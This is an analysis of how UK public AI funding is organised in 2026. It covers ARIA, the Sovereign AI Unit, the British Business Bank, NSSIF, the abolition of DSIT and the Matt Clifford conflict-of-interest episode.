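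ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab is part of a wider programme, Scaling Compute, which aims to make AI much cheaper to run. In spring 2026, ARIA planned a £1 million contract for a partner to work on one of the lab's computer clusters (ARIA, 2026). The lab then gained a role in the unit's own spending when HM Treasury announced the £100 million competition on 31 August and named the lab and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as joint leaders of the challenge on efficient computing.

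This is a sensible use of both bodies, because the unit supplies the money and ARIA's specialists know the technology, while the AIRR gives the winners somewhere to test it. The competition is for technology that is past early research but still needs to be proven with a real customer. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain’s AI startups* puts the contracts at £250,000 to £10 million, with most around £1 million to £3 million. At an average of £2 million, the full budget would pay for 50 contracts across all the challenges.

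A chip company that succeeds could then sell to the government on a larger scale. Kendall described a commitment of up to £100 million to buy British AI hardware once it meets a performance standard. This covers finished products, while the competition pays for development and trials. Hardware is the only field where public support runs from research to a first large order, with a different kind of funding at each step.

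This closeness could create conflicts of interest. The challenge on efficient computing is for systems that combine different types of chip, which is Callosum's business. If Callosum applied, ARIA would be helping to lead a competition entered by a company it had supported, and the unit would be paying for a contract that could raise the value of its shares in Callosum. Rival bidders would want to know who had judged the entries.

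## Is public funding for AI in the UK fragmented?

People who call public funding for technology fragmented usually mean that companies can't tell which public body to approach, that several bodies pay for the same thing, or that nobody directs the whole system. For AI, the evidence is strongest that companies struggle to find the right funder. The evidence on direction is mixed, because abolishing DSIT spread AI policy across government but brought most of the funders under one department.

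Much of the criticism predates the unit and concerns British innovation funding in general. DSIT presented the unit as a solution to "fragmented support".

### Finding the right funder

In December 2024, a month before the government announced plans for the unit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Louis Taylor, the chief executive of the British Business Bank. In the transcript, *Scaling up* (2024), one peer complained of a "plethora of different funds" and another asked whether some needed combining. Taylor admitted that the bank alone had 21 programmes and that even he struggled to keep track of them.

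Taylor's remedy was to hide the complexity from customers. The bank was reorganising its staff by skill, such as choosing fund managers or structuring guarantees, so that a company could explain what it needed and the bank would find the right programme. The bank had also signed an agreement with Innovate UK in 2023 on handing over companies as they moved from the laboratory to the market. Both measures help companies that already deal with one of the two bodies, but do less for founders who have not found either.

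Ministers have mostly responded by offering help with navigating the system. In their reply to MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which the committee published in October as *Investing in the UK economy* (2026), they credited the Office for Investment, the Business Growth Service and a Public Investment Roundtable with making support "more joined-up", and pointed to a new "concierge" service for scale-ups. None of these measures reduces the number of funders, but that may not matter much to founders, who care more about how many applications they have to write.

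By that standard, the unit only partly solves the problem. It offers investment, computing time, grants, visas and government contracts under one name, but companies must apply separately for the computing time, the grants and the contracts. Innovate UK's own "sovereign AI" competition was not a route to any of them.

The government also keeps adding schemes. Koopman put the October Budget's package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. The higher of the two published figures for the unit's share, £140 million, is at most a fifth of that. Among the other items, HM Treasury listed a £25 million challenge fund for companies working on AI and cyber security. A start-up that makes AI agents safer to use could reasonably apply to that fund or to the unit's £100 million competition, which has a challenge on that subject.

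### Do public bodies duplicate each other?

In June 2026, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee made the broadest case for reform. Beyond the Vote's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026), a summary of the committee's report, lists "public finance consolidation" among seven areas for change. In a press release reprinted by nen.press as *MPs call for radical overhaul of Britain’s investment system*, the committee blamed decades of "individually defensible policy decisions" for weakening the institutions that should connect savings with businesses.

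The committee was writing about the whole economy, in which it estimated that 380,000 businesses want finance and can't get it. Its complaint was that money doesn't reach companies, which doesn't suggest that AI start-ups have too many public investors. Travers Smith, unlike the committee, criticised the unit by name, but it was also concerned about a shortage of money.

The National Wealth Fund is one of two other state investors that could overlap with the unit and the bank. It mainly finances large infrastructure projects, along with some later-stage companies. Taylor told the Lords that there was "real clarity" about the line between the fund and the bank, but said that the space between them in the industrial strategy "still has to be defined". An AI software company is unlikely to fall into that space, but a chip company that wants to build a factory might.

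The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) is much closer to the unit. It invests in technologies with both civilian and security uses. NSSIF and the unit first invested together in November 2026, in Agon, a London company building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can train and test military AI. The round raised $70 million and valued Agon at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office. An investment of £10 million, the unit's usual maximum, would have been almost a fifth of the round and bought about 3% of the company. The same sum bought at most 0.2% of Fractile, so the unit's money could have made a real difference to Agon.

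Ministers justified both funds' investments in Agon on grounds of national security, so the two remits overlap. Two funds can invest in the same round without waste, since each could have supplied part of any public money Agon needed. Overlap is wasteful when funds repeat each other's checks or run separate competitions for similar work, as the unit and Innovate UK have done with datasets.

The British Business Bank has dealt with a larger overlap by setting an order of priority. Taylor expected the British Growth Partnership, through which the bank invests pension money, to consider at least 80% of the same deals as the bank's subsidiary British Patient Capital. The bank planned to use the pension money first and add government money only if the company still needed more. The unit and the bank could adopt a similar rule, but they would have to decide which of them invests first and what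 the other must add to justify joining.

### Who is in charge after DSIT?

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), outlined what would replace it. Three ministers gave more detail in a letter, which *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 11 September. The table combines the fact sheet with that letter, and adds ARIA's sponsorship from a ministerial letter of 18 September.

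| Department | Main AI and technology responsibilities, September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cabinet Office, with the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute, use of AI in the civil service |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) | AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics; sponsorship of ARIA |
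| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Cyber security, digital skills, broadband, digital government, oversight of the technology sector |
| Treasury | The AI Economics Institute, shared with the prime minister's office |

Peers attacked the change within a day. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* takes its title from one peer's criticism, and another peer warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI". Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that the change would take time and resources away from policy work in fast-moving fields. It also cites the committee's finding that the previous reorganisation, which moved the Government Digital Service into DSIT in 2024, had caused operational delays.

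Some of the predicted disruption followed. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that, two weeks after the announcement, MPs were still asking who was responsible for what. Onwurah complained that ministers had not confirmed press reports of where DSIT's teams would go (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). In their September letter, ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had not been assigned to a department and that some staff did not know where they would work. Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then called witnesses from the Institute for Government, the Royal Society, the Startup Coalition and other organisations to a hearing on 15 September. The committee's notice for the session, *Machinery of government changes* (2026), listed the splitting of DSIT's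 work, the new AI Taskforce and the consequences for UKRI on the agenda.

The AI Taskforce is the government's answer to the criticism that nobody is in charge. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it, attends Cabinet and holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names the Vaccines Taskforce as a model. Ministers had also compared the Sovereign AI Unit to the Vaccines Taskforce 18 months earlier.

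Unlike the Vaccines Taskforce, which had one job and bought the vaccines itself, the AI Taskforce has to direct a strategy and change public services, and its published remit doesn't mention control over the budgets of the bank, UKRI or ARIA. Narayan's two posts are therefore the strongest link between the strategy and the money, and that link depends on one person holding both. The link also has limits. Onwurah's September letter to Narayan, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), covered both AI safety and the leadership of ARIA. The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on ARIA and left the safety questions for Narayan to answer separately (McDonald (2026)).

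The reorganisation may have reduced fragmentation among the funders themselves. Before July, the business department was responsible for the British Business Bank, while DSIT was responsible for UKRI, ARIA and the unit. DBIST is the old business department with science and innovation added. Its remit runs "from foundational research to starting and scaling-up innovative firms", with closer links to the bank and the National Wealth Fund. One secretary of state can now ask why the bank and ARIA don't share information about a promising company, which would have taken two before July.

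The fact sheet doesn't name the unit, British Technology Investments (BTI) or UKRI. UKRI almost certainly belongs to DBIST, which took over research and has the science minister. The unit is also more likely to belong to DBIST than to the Cabinet Office, because the ministers' letter gave AI investment to DBIST. The Cabinet Office announces the unit's deals, which suggests that the unit moved there with AI strategy. But this is weaker evidence, because the Cabinet Office also led December's announcement on AI hardware, although semiconductors belong to DBIST. Its press releases may simply reflect Narayan's involvement. BTI, which DSIT owned, has probably moved to DBIST too.

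Each department has a senior official who must answer to Parliament for its spending, and MPs need to know which official to question if the fund loses money.

### A chip start-up's route through government

The table follows a hypothetical group of university researchers from the laboratory to the possible sale of their company. They have a design for a chip that runs AI models on less electricity.

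| What they need | Where they might go | Department responsible, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money for research | A UKRI research council or ARIA | DBIST |
| A grant for a prototype | Innovate UK | DBIST |
| A place to test the chip | The Scaling Inference Lab or the AIRR Foundry, a test supercomputer in Durham | DBIST |
| A first public shareholder | The unit | Probably DBIST |
| An investor with security expertise | NSSIF | Unclear; the Cabinet Office announced the Agon deal |
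| A first large order | The advance purchase commitment for AI chips | DBIST and the Cabinet Office |
| £10 million or more to grow | British Business Bank | DBIST |
| A factory | National Wealth Fund | Treasury |
| Clearance to sell to a foreign buyer | Investment Security Unit, which examines takeovers for security risks | DBIST |

Few companies would need every step. Many chip firms pay another company to manufacture their designs rather than build a factory. Even so, the founders might explain their company to six or seven public bodies in a few years. Most of these bodies answer to the same department, so the route is less fragmented than it looks to the founders.

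The bodies also judge companies by different criteria. Innovate UK assesses whether the technology works. Taylor called its approval a "kitemark" and wanted to introduce the companies that earned it to the bank's fund managers, who could then concentrate on whether the product would sell. The unit considers whether the company matters to Britain, and the government, as a customer, needs a chip that performs well. But they all need the same basic facts about who owns the company, who holds its patents and how much cash it has, and the founders should have to supply these only once.

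The advance purchase commitment shows the later steps can follow quickly. An early government order gives a young company something to show investors and a reason to finish the product. The commitment also grew beyond the £100 million Kendall had described. December's contracts for OLIX, Fractile and Lumai came to £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The hardware will go into the AI Research Resource.

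Fractile had already received money from ARIA, and it won its contract less than four weeks after the unit and the bank announced their investments. The department mentions the unit's stakes in Fractile and OLIX but none in Lumai, so a company apparently didn't need the unit as a shareholder to win an order. But these companies all succeeded, so we can't tell from them how many chip designers gave up after a second or third application.

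Public support for AI hardware is also unusually well coordinated. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), issued jointly with DBIST, ARIA and UKRI, reports on a single AI Hardware Plan covering research, testing, investment, skills and government purchasing. It announced £25 million to expand the Scaling Inference Lab and £9.8 million for the Durham machine. A founder can find most of the available help in one document, even though the government has not merged any of the bodies that provide it.

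### The case for several funders

A single AI funder would be easier to find, but it would have to apply one attitude to risk. The British Business Bank expects to recover its money. Taylor told the Lords that the government should get back the £3.5 billion of finance and guarantees that the bank provided in 2023, "and a bit more". ARIA, by contrast, exists to fund research that may produce nothing. If one organisation did both, projects with measurable returns would probably crowd out the others because they are easier to defend to the Treasury.

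Having several funders also gives an unusual idea more than one chance. If three funders each reject 70% of the unusual but good proposals they receive, and judge independently, about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) will be rejected by all three. However, more bad ideas also get funded. If each funder mistakenly backs 10% of bad proposals, about 27% of them will find at least one backer.

That trade-off makes sense for early-stage technology, where a funder can lose only what it put in and a rare success can pay for many failures, but it would not make sense for a £750 million supercomputer.

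The benefit of having several funders disappears if they copy each other. If the second and third accept the first one's rejection of a proposal, the founders have wasted two more applications. Taylor's plan to rely on Innovate UK's judgement of technology carries this risk. It saves work when Innovate UK is right, but a company that Innovate UK misjudged may find the bank harder to persuade too. Sharing facts about a company but judging it separately would save most of the same work without passing on one funder's mistakes.

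ARIA also needs to be independent of companies that gain from public decisions, and it had trouble with this in 2026. On 31 July officials learned that its chair, Matt Clifford, intended to take a job at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. They decided that he could do both jobs with safeguards, which they agreed in August. He would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use information from ARIA to help the company.

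Clifford's new job at Anthropic became known on 2 September. Two days later Onwurah described it as a global lobbying role and called combining it with chairing ARIA "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September, writing that the new job should not "distract from the vital work that ARIA does".

McDonald allowed Clifford to stay under stricter rules until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. The rules barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic in that time and required it to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to improve how the department handles conflicts of interest.

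Officials deserve credit for acting before the news was public, but their original solution of recusal was weak. It works when a conflict affects only occasional decisions. Much of ARIA's work involves AI, and a decision about chips or safety research could affect Anthropic without anyone mentioning the company. A chair who withdrew from all such discussions could hardly have led the agency. The conflict also limited ARIA's own work, because the ban on partnerships ruled out possible research with a leading AI company for two months.

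Having several funders limited the damage. The conflict affected only ARIA, so a start-up that distrusted it that autumn could still apply to Innovate UK or the unit. If one body had controlled all public money for AI, its chair's new employer would have been a problem for every applicant.

But keeping organisations separate protects their independence less when the same people move between them. Clifford wrote the plan that led to the unit while chairing ARIA, and had also advised the prime minister on AI. The unit's chair, James Wise, comes from a venture firm that has invested alongside it. Britain has few people who understand both AI and investment, so its public funders will keep hiring from the companies and venture firms their decisions affect.
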